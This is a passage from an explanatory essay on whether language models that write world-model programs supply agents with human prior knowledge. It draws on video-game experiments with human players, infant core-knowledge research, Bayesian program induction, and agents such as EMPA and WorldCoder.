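# Can language models that write programs give agents human prior knowledge about the world?

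## What does the claim say?

People can usually work out what to do in an unfamiliar video game within a few minutes. They already know that ladders lead upward and that fire is best avoided. What a learner expects of the world before seeing any data from a task is called prior knowledge, or a prior. Programs that learn games by trial and error usually start with almost no prior knowledge.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference prior knowledge makes. Forty people played a simple platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess, with no instructions and no feedback except a signal on finishing. They needed just under a minute, or about 3,000 action inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, needed about 4 million. The researchers then redrew the game with textures that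 gave no hint of what anything was. Forty new players needed about 6,500 inputs, more than twice as many. The agent again needed about 4 million, since it had started with no expectations about ladders or princesses.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and computer code, most of it written by people. The claim is that this training gives them much of what people know about objects, tools, causes and goals, and that an agent can use this knowledge by having a language model write a program that describes how its surroundings work. The agent runs the program to predict the effects of its actions and chooses those that should achieve its goal. When a prediction is wrong, the agent gives the language model the failed case, and the model corrects the program. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) rely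 on the language model only for "fuzzy prior knowledge" of how the world might be and for the ability to write and debug code.

### A key, a locked door and a program

Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* sets out the standard terms for describing such situations. At each step, the agent receives a description of the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. It aims to collect as much reward as it can.

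In a simple example, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid. A wall fills the middle column, except for a locked door halfway down. The agent starts at the left edge of the middle row, and a key lies in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the green square at the right edge of the middle row ends the game with a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The agent's six actions are moving up, down, left or right, picking up an object on its own square, and opening a door next to it. The state is a list of objects and their properties, such as where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked.

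A person would fetch the key, unlock the door and walk to the green square, which takes ten actions. An agent that picks actions at random would do this in ten actions about once in 20 million attempts. It would succeed more often if it could take more actions, but every reward is 0 until it reaches the green square, so the rewards give it no guidance before then.

What would help is a world model: anything that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. The central part of a world model is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In this grid the agent can be in 40 different states before the game ends, and six actions in each make 240 cases. A table with 240 entries would do as a transition function, but the agent would have to try every case to fill it in, and a grid with the wall somewhere else would need a new table. A program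 can hold the same function as a few general rules:

```python
def transition(state, action):
    if action == "pick up" and state.agent == state.key:
        state.carrying = "key"
    if action == "open" and beside(state.agent, state.door):
        if state.carrying == "key":
            state.door_locked = False
    if action in ["up", "down", "left", "right"]:
        target = square_after(state.agent, action)
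        if not blocked(state, target):   # wall, edge or locked door
            state.agent = target
    return state
```

These rules cover all 240 cases and also apply to other layouts with a key and a door. Using the program and a second short function for the reward, the agent can find the ten-step route by simulation, in at most 240 calls, before it moves.

A program world model is a world model written as a program. Many papers call it a code world model, but that name also refers to a language model trained to predict the output of computer programs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the setup in which the language model itself predicts each next state. In a program world model, the language model writes the code, and the code together with the machine that runs it is the world model.

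Writing the program automatically is a case of program synthesis, which Gulwani, Polozov and Singh define in *Program Synthesis* as finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as some specification. Here the specification is the agent's record of what happened, which the program has to reproduce. Finding such a program is hard because there are so many candidates. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that an alphabet of 128 characters gives about 10²¹ strings of length ten, and the short function above is several hundred characters long.

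Before language models, a common way to make the search for programs manageable was to use a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one kind of problem. Most programs cannot be expressed in it, so there are far fewer to search. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, describe the benefits and limits of this approach in EMPA, a game-playing agent from 2021. EMPA wrote its rules in a language made for Atari-style games and learned many games about as fast as people do. But the language covers little beyond what happens when objects collide, and a learner with broad competence would need many such languages. In effect, the designers had put the prior knowledge in by hand. EMPA is an example of theory-based reinforcement learning, in which agents learn an explicit, causal, object-based program of their environment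 and plan with it. The "theory" is modelled on people's intuitive theories, their everyday causal understanding of how things fall or why others act. Language models let agents of this type write in a general language such as Python, because training the model has already done much of the computation that search would require.

The measure for all these agents is sample efficiency, which is how little interaction with the environment a learner needs to reach a given performance. On the platform game, people were over a thousand times more sample-efficient than the reinforcement-learning agent.

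### Bayes' rule for programs

A few observations seldom settle which program is right. Suppose the agent tries to open the door empty-handed and nothing happens. It fetches the key, tries again, and the door opens. Several rules fit that record, and Bayes' rule gives the way to rank them:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the program's probability in the light of the data. The next term measures how well the program fits. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, work with deterministic programs, for which the fit is 1 if the program reproduces every observation and 0 if it gets any wrong. The last term is the prior. With invented priors for three rules, the door works out like this:

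| Rule | Prior | After failing without the key | After opening with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens if the agent carries the key | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| The door opens if the agent carries anything | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| The door never opens | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Both surviving rules fit perfectly, and further play in this grid cannot distinguish them because the key is the only object there that the agent can carry. The preference for the first rule comes entirely from the prior.

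An older prior, which goes back to Solomonoff's work on induction, gives shorter programs higher probability. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies it to programs that describe other agents' behaviour. This prior favours the wrong rule for a locked door, because a Python test for "carrying anything" takes fewer characters than a test for "carrying the key". A preference for short programs doesn't supply the knowledge that keys open locks and teapots do not.

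Nobody can write down a sensible prior for every possible Python program, but a language model can stand in for one because it assigns a probability to any string of text, including programs. Chan and Cotterell use the model in two roles. As the prior, it gives each program a probability before the learner has asked for any new data. As a proposal distribution, from which candidates are drawn, it writes programs from a prompt that also includes the newer data. These candidates tend to fit, but the newer data affects their frequencies twice, once through the prompt and once through the check. Chan and Cotterell correct for this by weighting each candidate that fits by its prior probability divided by its proposal probability. Tang and colleagues look for a single program that fits, without this correction.

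### A million proposals against eight

Suppose that blind search, which draws programs at random, has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of drawing the right one on each try, and that the language model has a 1 in 8 chance of writing it. Both numbers are invented. If the draws are independent, the expected number of proposals up to the first success is 1 divided by the probability, which is 1,000,000 for blind search and 8 for the language model. The language model would still miss the right program in eight proposals about a third of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes 23 proposals from the language model and about 3 million from blind search.

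Singhal and colleagues make the same argument in general form and test it. They had GPT-5 write up to five candidate programs per task from 100 labelled examples, then chose among them using another 100. With access to tools, the model found programs with perfect test accuracy on ten of thirteen tasks, including deciding whether a 100-digit number is prime.

The ratio of a million to eight is a saving in computation. The saving in data is much smaller, as a bound from Chan and Cotterell shows. If a program agrees with the truth on N randomly drawn examples, then with 95% confidence its error rate is at most (ln(1/prior) + ln 20)/N. With the two invented probabilities as priors, guaranteeing an error below 5% at that confidence takes 337 examples for the less favoured program and 102 for the favoured one. A prior 125,000 times higher therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of about three.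 However, an agent in a grid does not draw its examples at random, and a good prior also helps it choose which experiment to run, which the bound does not account for. For example, an agent that expects keys to open doors will try the key on the door early.

Eight proposals are also of little use to an agent that cannot recognise the right one. The agent can check each candidate by running it on the recorded transitions, which takes almost no compute in a small grid. But this check rejects only candidates that contradict those transitions, and the incorrect rule "opens if the agent carries anything" fits them all.

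The gap is more serious when the language model gives the right program almost no probability. Suppose the designer of the grid decides that the door opens only for an agent with empty hands. A language model trained on ordinary text might give that rule a probability of 1 in a billion. It would then need a billion proposals on average to find the rule, a thousand times as many as blind search. Singhal and colleagues have a task that behaves somewhat like this, in which the labels depend on a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input. Accuracy on that task stayed at chance, 50.1%. Chan and Cotterell found a related weakness in six fairly small open models: the answer that the model rated most probable before any queries was right far less often than its probability implied.

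People's priors mislead them too. Dubey and colleagues built a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. Thirty players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Usefulness, generality and human-likeness

The statement that language models give agents human prior knowledge runs together three claims of different strength:

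1. Usefulness: the model's knowledge speeds up learning.
2. Generality: that knowledge is general, and is more than recall of tasks in the training data.
3. Human-likeness: what the model expects resembles what people expect.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A model that had memorised every published game would be useful only in those games. A model whose expectations were general but very unlike people's could satisfy the first two claims and still be a poor guide to how people think.

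Usefulness is the easiest to test, by comparing how much interaction agents need with and without the language model. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* that their agent, Pinductor, was up to 330 times more sample-efficient than standard methods that learn from scratch. But Pinductor also starts with a description of the task, ten hand-picked recordings of play and a list of the kinds of object it will meet, so the gain may not come entirely from the language model's knowledge. A better test would keep that help fixed and vary only the language model. Six and colleagues did some of this, and performance rose with the model's capability.

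A language model may do well on a game by recalling it from training instead of applying general knowledge. Tang and colleagues write that their model had almost surely learned Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle they tested it on, from its training data. Tests could avoid this problem by using games that nobody had published before the model's training, or familiar games with altered rules, such as the door that opens only when the player's hands are empty. Another test replaces words such as "key" and "door" with empty labels to see how much the learner relied on them. A drop in performance on this test is ambiguous, because Dubey and colleagues' human players also slowed down when the pictures lost their meaning, and they were not recalling that particular game. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people beat five leading models of the time at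 learning how 43 small interactive grid worlds work. This is evidence against generality, though perhaps weak evidence, because the people also spent a larger share of their actions on resetting the world, and some of the gap may come from how they explored.

A model's prior counts as human-like only if the model and people expect the same things before they see any data, including the same wrong things. Good scores do not establish this. An agent with a human prior should walk straight to the princess and miss the hidden rewards. Another standard is core knowledge, the proposal in developmental psychology that infants start with a few specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the goals that people and models set themselves.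 People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the five models tested either exploited a single solution or did surprisingly badly. A prior covers more than choosing goals, so this does not settle whether models and people agree about how doors work. Any likeness would also need tracing to its source. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a way to learn a prior from human judgments. If a system tuned like that matched people, the match would not show that ordinary training on text had produced it.

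## What do people already know when they meet a new game?

When Dubey and colleagues redrew their robot-and-princess game with meaningless textures, players could no longer use several kinds of prior knowledge at once. They could not recognize fire as harmful or see which parts of the screen would hold the robot up. To find out which kind of knowledge matters most, the researchers built a larger game and blocked each kind separately.

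### Taking a game apart

In the larger game the player climbs ladders between platforms, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching an angry pink creature, landing on a spike or falling off the bottom restarts the game. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played twice. They told players to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys but didn't tell them the goal. Players had 30 minutes and earned $1 for finishing. The layout, the reward and the shortest route were the same in every version.

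| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Object meanings masked | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances masked | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Object meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances and visual similarity masked | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
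| Object meanings masked, objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All four masked: meanings, objects, affordances, similarity | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

To mask meanings, the researchers replaced the creature, spikes, key, door and ladders with plain coloured blocks. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With the blocks, only 42 of 120 players did, so people had been using the pictures to work out what the game would reward. Players did even worse when the meanings were reversed, so that dangerous things looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies.

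Plain blocks still stand out from the background, and people treat whatever stands out as a place worth visiting. The decoy version removed this cue by covering every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing.

An affordance is an action that an object suggests, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. To mask affordances, the researchers filled the empty space with textures much like those of the platforms and ladders, and left the key, door and enemies recognisable. Players lost time at first, but once they found a texture that supported them, they could look for more of it. So the researchers made another version in which every platform and ladder had a different texture. Players could not use what they learned about one platform to recognise the next, and they were still slow near the top of the game.

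With all four kinds of cue gone, players wandered almost at random. So many quit that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average covers only the people who finished, it understates the difficulty. Even these players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves you left, and this knowledge matters too. Turning the original game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the average time to nearly three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

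To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning agent on matching versions of the smaller robot-and-princess game, because the larger one was too hard for the agents of the time. Masking meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the agent, but masking similarity nearly doubled the interactions it needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same visual filters everywhere in the picture and so tends to treat similar-looking patches alike. On this account, the agent did have one prior, built into its design. The control is a good one, though it used a simpler game than the people played and its results were averaged over only five successful runs.

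### The ranking and the infants

The researchers use these results to rank the priors. The idea that distinct objects are worth exploring comes first, followed by the idea that things that look alike behave alike. Meanings and affordances come next, about level with each other, and knowing how to operate particular objects comes last. Only the number of deaths clearly separates the top two, since players took 7.7 minutes without the first and 7.6 without the second. Each of these two versions also adds a change to a milder one. Hiding the objects added 3.4 minutes to the time for the version with masked meanings, and removing similarity added 2.9 minutes to the time for the version with masked affordances.

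Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire these priors in roughly the same order. By two months, infants expect an object to move as one connected, bounded thing. Between three and five months, they start to group things by similarity. They begin to recognize individual objects rapidly at 18 to 24 months, and at 18 months they can tell whether a drop is a step they can walk down or a cliff.

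The match is attractive, but it is weak evidence. With four priors, two of them tied, the orders would agree by chance about one time in twelve. The dates also depend on the choice of test. In Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff" experiments, infants who could only crawl refused to cross a sheet of glass over an apparent drop, even with a parent calling from the other side. A safer reading is that the priors whose loss hurt players most are also very general, and that something like them is present in the first months of life.

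### What infants expect of objects

The claim about two-month-olds comes from research led by Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that the mind has a small number of separate systems, each with its own principles and limits, on which all later learning builds. They reject both the idea that the mind is a single general-purpose learning device and the idea that it is a large collection of devices that each evolved for one job. They name four systems, for objects, agents, number and the geometry of the surroundings, and suggest a fifth for social partners. Spelke (2022), in *What Babies Know*, counts at least six. The list is still changing, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a standard.

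The object system is the best studied. It has three principles:

- Cohesion: an object stays in one piece, with a definite boundary, as it moves.
- Continuity: an object travels from place to place without gaps in its path and without passing through other objects.
- Contact: objects do not act on one another at a distance.

Infants cannot report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, then look longer when it changes, especially if the change seems bigger to them. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes how she and Philip Kellman used this method with four-month-olds. The infants watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the block to show either one whole rod or two short rods separated by a gap. If the infants had assumed that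 the rod continued behind the block, they should have looked longer at the two short rods.

When the rod was stationary, the infants looked equally long at both outcomes, so they had apparently assumed neither. When its two visible ends moved back and forth together, infants took them for one object. In a further experiment, they still did so when their chair moved with the rod, which kept the rod's image in the same place in their view. So they were responding to the rod's motion through space, not to a shifting image on the retina.

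Fei Xu and Susan Carey found that ten-month-olds use the paths objects take, but not their kinds, to judge how many there are. Infants watched a toy duck and a child's shoe come out from behind a screen in turn, never both at once. When the screen went away, they were no more surprised to see one object than two. They had noticed the difference between duck and shoe, because they looked longer at this show than at one with two identical shoes, but they did not use it to count objects. Infants who saw objects emerge from two screens with an empty gap between them did expect two, since one object could not have crossed the gap unseen.

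Infants' knowledge has other gaps. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) found that infants of 6 and 10 months expected a hidden object to travel on a connected, unobstructed path, but infants of 4 and 6 months did not seem to expect it to keep moving smoothly. Infants have no consistent expectations about shadows or sand piles (Spelke, 2013), and no separate categories for food or tools. They can keep track of only about three objects at a time. Adults can follow three or four moving objects on a screen, and lose track when the objects break up or jump about. Spelke and Kinzler take this shared limit as a sign that the same system operates throughout life.

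The other systems also combine abstract content with odd limits. Three-month-olds who have watched a hand reach over a barrier look longer if it makes the same detour after the barrier has gone, so they seem to expect agents to act efficiently. Six-month-olds can tell two groups of dots apart only if one has at least about twice as many as the other, such as 8 and 4. Toddlers who are disoriented in a room use its shape to guide their search and ignore a brightly coloured wall.

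Spelke reports that evidence for the continuity principle sometimes fails to replicate when infants see videos instead of real objects, which is a problem for anyone interested in video games. She suspects that editing is the cause, because objects on television jump at every cut. She may be right, but she proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

Spelke also endorses a suggestion by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the object system works like the physics engine in a video game. A physics engine is a program that takes the shapes, positions and motions of all the objects at one moment and computes their positions and motions at the next. The transition function of a program world model does essentially the same thing. Running the engine forward predicts where a hidden object will be, and running it backward with Bayes' rule infers properties the infant cannot see, such as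 weight. If the suggestion is right, a program is a natural format for some of what people know before they learn anything else.

### Could anyone get this from text?

Core knowledge, as Spelke describes it, seems hard to learn by reading. It works automatically and people are rarely aware of it, so they have little reason to write it down. But language does reflect some of it. Infants' first words tend to name what the core systems pick out, and short grammatical elements such as "in", "on" and the plural ending express relations that a single system can represent. Words also let infants do things the core systems can't do alone. When someone said "Look, a truck" and "Look, a duck" as the objects appeared, infants did infer that the screen hid two things. Spelke thinks that most of what adults know comes from other people, largely through language. If she is right, a model trained on text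 should have much of the knowledge that language adds, but only indirect evidence of core knowledge itself.

Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, agrees that infants start out with concepts as well as sensations, and describes three systems of "core cognition", for objects, agents and number. Part of her evidence is that by two months a baby has seen objects disappear behind barriers thousands of times but has probably never seen a rod go into a cylinder, yet infants start to apply the same constraints to both events at the same age. If they learned these constraints from observed regularities, the learning should be more piecemeal.

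Carey thinks that more changes afterwards, and that children acquire concepts they could not previously have expressed as well as adding facts to the core. Many young children say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs 0 grams, because they have a single notion of heaviness where adults have separate concepts of weight and density. Her best-known example is counting. American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but take another year and a half to two years to work out how counting represents number. At first the words are placeholders, which means that, like "a, b, c", their only meaning is their relation to other symbols. Children then attach the first few words to sets of one, two and three things, which core cognition can represent, and eventually notice that each step along the list means one more thing. Carey calls this process Quinian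 bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Text gives a language model an enormous web of placeholders, but the model starts without the infant's representations of objects to fill them in. However, Carey's case that babies are born with the concept of an object rests partly on there being no known way for them to learn it. She says bootstrapping could in principle do it, but it needs external symbols, which young babies don't have. A language model has little besides external symbols, so her argument that babies cannot have learned the concept does not show that a language model couldn't.

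Alison Gopnik and her colleagues doubt that there is a fixed core. Gopnik and Meltzoff (1997), in *Words, Thoughts, and Theories*, argue that infants and young children learn about the world as scientists do, by forming theories and revising them. In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman say that newborns may well have innate theories, but that these too are open to revision, so that it is "theories all the way down". Core systems are supposed to stay the same for life, so the evidence that adults share infants' tracking limits favours Spelke here, at least for objects.

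This account is the most favourable to learning from text. Gopnik and Wellman emphasise that children learn causes by experimenting, watching other people and being taught. Text contains plenty of reports of what people did, as well as instructions and explanations. Gopnik and Meltzoff also hold that the language children hear leads them to reorganise their theories. Reading doesn't let an agent experiment, but playing a game does. If the agent writes a program and revises it after each failed prediction, that program is quite close to what these psychologists mean by a theory.

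The last possibility is that general learning from rich enough input is sufficient, with no special starting point. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports a test of this idea on V-JEPA, a neural network that learned by filling in blanked-out regions of ordinary videos. It predicted an abstract description of the missing regions, which it had also learned, rather than their pixels. The researchers adapted the method used with infants by showing the network possible and impossible events and treating its prediction error as a measure of surprise. On three sets of test videos, the error was larger for impossible events, including violations of the rule that objects continue to exist when out of sight. The researchers conclude that core knowledge does not have to be hardwired.

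That is strong evidence that learning can produce such expectations, but much weaker evidence that it does so in babies. Newly hatched chicks show some of the same abilities with no visual experience, and Spelke stresses that children learn from far less information than such machines. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also questions whether video is enough. Text is a much less direct source than video, because a video shows the ball rolling behind the sofa and coming out the other side, while a book mentions it only if the writer thought it worth mentioning. Researchers can directly test whether models trained mainly on text have core knowledge.

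### General priors and specific knowledge

For an agent in a game, the content of human knowledge matters more than its origin, and Dubey and colleagues make the most useful distinction about that content. Some of what players know is specific: keys open doors, ladders are for climbing, and spikes are dangerous. Some of it is general: the world contains objects, objects are worth investigating, and similar things behave alike. Core knowledge, which includes the principles of cohesion, continuity and contact, is all general and includes nothing about keys.

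In Gopnik and Wellman's account, a specific theory describes what causes what, while a framework theory describes what kinds of things and causes to expect in a domain, and so makes some specific theories more probable than others. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the prior P(program) becomes P(program | framework). People often have the framework before the specific theories. Three- and four-year-olds know that living things have different insides from manufactured ones, but will say that an egg contains blood and guts. Frameworks can also come from experience. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw a few pairs of blocks banged together, and some pairs made a noise. The children worked out that there were three hidden types, of which the first set off the second and the second set off the third, and they assumed that new blocks would belong to one of these types.

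A variation on the locked door shows how much each kind of knowledge helps. Suppose a room contains a key, a teapot, a shoe and a lamp, and exactly one of them opens the door. A learner who knows only that some object opens the door tries them in random order and needs 2.5 attempts on average. A learner who also knows about keys needs one. If the designer has made the teapot open the door instead, the second learner wastes an attempt on the key and then needs two more on average, three in all. Specific knowledge therefore saves 1.5 attempts when it is right and adds half an attempt when it is wrong. A learner without the general idea has no short list to work through, because as far as it knows the door might open on the fortieth step or when the agent stands in a corner.

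General priors can mislead as well. The players who ran to the princess and missed the hidden rewards may have done so because they knew that games are about rescuing princesses, or because she was the one distinct object in an otherwise empty space. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but replacing the princess with a coloured block would have.

In experiments with language models, replacing words such as "key" and "door" with meaningless labels removes specific knowledge but leaves general knowledge intact, as the coloured blocks did for Dubey and colleagues' players. The ARC benchmarks aim for the same separation with puzzles intended to need only core knowledge. Neither removes the prior that mattered most to the human players, which was knowing what counts as an object. In many grid-world experiments, including the five-by-five example with the key, the agent receives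 its state as a list of objects with their types and positions. The list supplies that prior and much of the second-ranked one, since two things with the type "door" obviously belong together. When an agent in that setting learns quickly with a language model's help, part of its speed therefore comes from knowledge the designers put in the list.

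## Why would a model trained on text and code hold that knowledge?

Before language models could write programs, researchers who wanted an agent with human prior knowledge had to build that knowledge in themselves, and the agent needed more than a list of objects. EMPA, a game-playing agent from 2021, shows how much they had to build in and how it helped.

### The knowledge built into EMPA

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had EMPA describe every game in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small language for Atari-style games. A description has three parts:

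- Objects: the classes of thing in the game and how each moves by itself. A class may stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line or chase another class.
- Interactions: what happens when an object of one class touches an object of another. EMPA chooses from 14 effects, such as destroying, teleporting or collecting.
- Endings: EMPA considers only rules under which the player wins or loses when no objects of some class remain.

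A rule can also depend on what the player carries, so it is easy to write that the locked door stops the player unless they have a key.

EMPA learns by Bayes' rule, and its prior treats all descriptions as equally probable. Its knowledge lies in the language the descriptions are written in, which excludes nearly everything before learning starts. With ten classes of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions. This is fewer than the number of possible 20-character strings, and the Python function for the locked door is far longer than 20 characters.

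VGDL also makes the remaining search easy. The classes of two objects alone determine what happens when they touch, so bumping into one blue block shows what happens with every blue block. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so a few dozen collisions can settle most of the rules. EMPA therefore heads for objects it has not yet touched, and it touches things again after picking something up, because a door that blocked it before may now open.

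Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They showed every object as a plain block of one colour and shuffled the colours between players, so nobody could recognise a key. This took away most of people's specific knowledge and left their general knowledge. Each player's score was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's score was between a tenth of the human score and ten times it on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than the human score on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep reinforcement-learning agent was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels within 1,000 steps. The deep reinforcement-learning agent took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished the rest.

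These results depend on a close match between the games and the language. The researchers took 17 of their 27 basic games from a competition whose games are all written in VGDL, designed the other ten in a similar style, and made the remaining games by varying these 27. They leave open whether EMPA would do as well in worlds that fit its language less closely. For example, VGDL allows effects only on contact, so it has no direct way to describe a lamp that lights up when the player presses a switch across the room. EMPA was also given information about which object it controlled and which objects were walls. It was slow, mainly because it planned by running the game engine repeatedly, and the researchers allowed it up to 24 hours per game. Ahmed and colleagues add that Bayesian inference of this kind can become intractable when the language allows many more theories.

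### Narrow languages and blind search

In *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs*, Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) designed a wider language, Autumn, in which clicks and hidden quantities can trigger rules, as well as collisions. In one of their games, the player can shoot only after collecting coins, and the screen never shows how many coins are left. Their search algorithm, AutumnSynth, first looks for rules based only on what is visible. If none explains why only some clicks fire a bullet, it adds a hidden variable.

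AutumnSynth found programs that reproduced the recorded play for 27 of Das and colleagues' 30 grid worlds and for 21 of 27 games from EMPA's collection. The searches took between two minutes and almost 39 hours. One version of the box-pushing game Sokoban took 19 minutes and another took more than eight hours, which the researchers attribute to the larger library of building blocks AutumnSynth had to search through for the slower one. They also had to adjust the building blocks by hand before AutumnSynth could handle EMPA's games.

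A narrow programming language is easy to search because people have already ruled out most programs. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) says such a language "effectively hardcodes symbolic knowledge". Python can express almost any rule, including the one for the lamp, but it allows too many programs to search blindly.

Language models can avoid searching through possible programs because their training amortises the search, meaning that computation done once is reused on many later problems. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, describe people as storing the results of past computation and reusing them on similar problems, as someone who knows that seven eights are 56 no longer has to add. A language model has seen so many programs in training that it can write a likely one without listing the alternatives. But this works only for problems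 that resemble the training data, so the proposal depends on what that data contains.

### The argument in four premises

1. Text records much of people's common sense.
2. Code records working simulations of games, physics and everyday procedures.
3. A language model that writes a program about a new environment draws on both.
4. Running the program exposes its errors, so the model's knowledge need only be roughly right.

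The best small-scale test of whether people's words convey their priors comes from Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They first measured what people expect of patterns on a four-by-four grid of red and white squares. Each person saw a grid with one square covered and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the pattern. The next person received the result with a different square covered. After many rounds, the grids reflected what people find natural. The researchers also used a neural network to generate control grids with similar statistics.

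The researchers then made a game of uncovering all the red squares while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the controls, but an agent trained on the human grids did better on the controls. The researchers next trained new agents that also had to predict an encoding of a written description of each grid. When people had written the descriptions, the agents behaved like people, improving on the human grids and getting worse on the controls. The agents did not behave this way when the descriptions were automatic lists of the row and column of every red square.

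So human wording carries some human expectations beyond the bare facts. But these writers were looking at the grids and were told to be as detailed as possible, and few people write about doors that way. Having the right concepts is also not enough. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* calls natural language a "vast reservoir of human concepts", but its results suggest that an unmodified language model does not infer rules from examples effectively on its own.

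Kumar and colleagues ran the same test with programs that drew the grids. Programs made only of basic commands, such as moving and turning a pen, gave the agents no significant human bias, but programs that also used subroutines extracted from earlier programs by a learning system did. Programmers write their code largely as named, reusable functions, so this result is encouraging for the idea that code stores human concepts, though it does not show that a model learns simulation from code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) comes closer. It compared how well models with and without extra training on code kept track of what was in a set of boxes after a series of operations. The extra training helped models with 13 and 70 billion parameters but barely helped those with 7 or 8 billion, which did no better than a random baseline on harder cases.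 Any simulator has to keep track of a changing state, but this task needed no knowledge of how the world works.

Wong and colleagues show a model combining words and code. They gave Codex, an early language model trained on code, an example program about coughs and diseases. They then described tug-of-war to it one sentence at a time, including that each person is lazy for some percentage of the time. Codex wrote a line that made every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, a detail missing from the description. The finished program matched the researchers' own model apart from names and exact numbers. Codex also turned a definition of *pāan'i*, a Northern Paiute word for a father's sister, into a working function, although a Google search for the word returned nothing at the time.

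In both cases, though, someone had told Codex the rules. A player who meets a new game gets no such explanation, and Wong and colleagues list building a model without one as an open problem. In 2023 they also thought machines were a long way from learning rules like those of a game engine well enough to model common sense. Later systems have got further. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write complete, runnable versions of Atari games from recordings of play. For Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game, the program predicted the next state correctly 48.7% of the time, against 0.3% for an earlier method.

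The last premise matters most, because it allows the others to be only partly true. A program that predicts an open door is either right or wrong, whereas people can go on accepting the sentence "keys open doors" despite any number of exceptions. *Code World Model* (2026) describes rules written as programs as "inspectable, testable, and revisable". AutumnSynth's results show that such tests are limited by what the recordings include. Its program for a game about magnets reproduced all 183 frames of the recording it was learned from. On new recordings it stayed correct for only 23.9% of the frames on average, because the first recording did not include one diagonal movement. Adding another recording raised the figure to 100%. A game about collecting and spending coins required seven recordings, since no single recording could show what happens with every number of coins.

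Some errors may never show up. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may not produce any informative output. Running a program tests it only on what the agent has seen, so its accuracy in other situations depends on the prior behind it.

### Why not let the model play?

The central idea of Tang and colleagues is that the language model "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world". Letting the model choose the moves might seem simpler, since it holds so much knowledge about keys and doors. There are three main alternatives, and each uses the model's knowledge differently.

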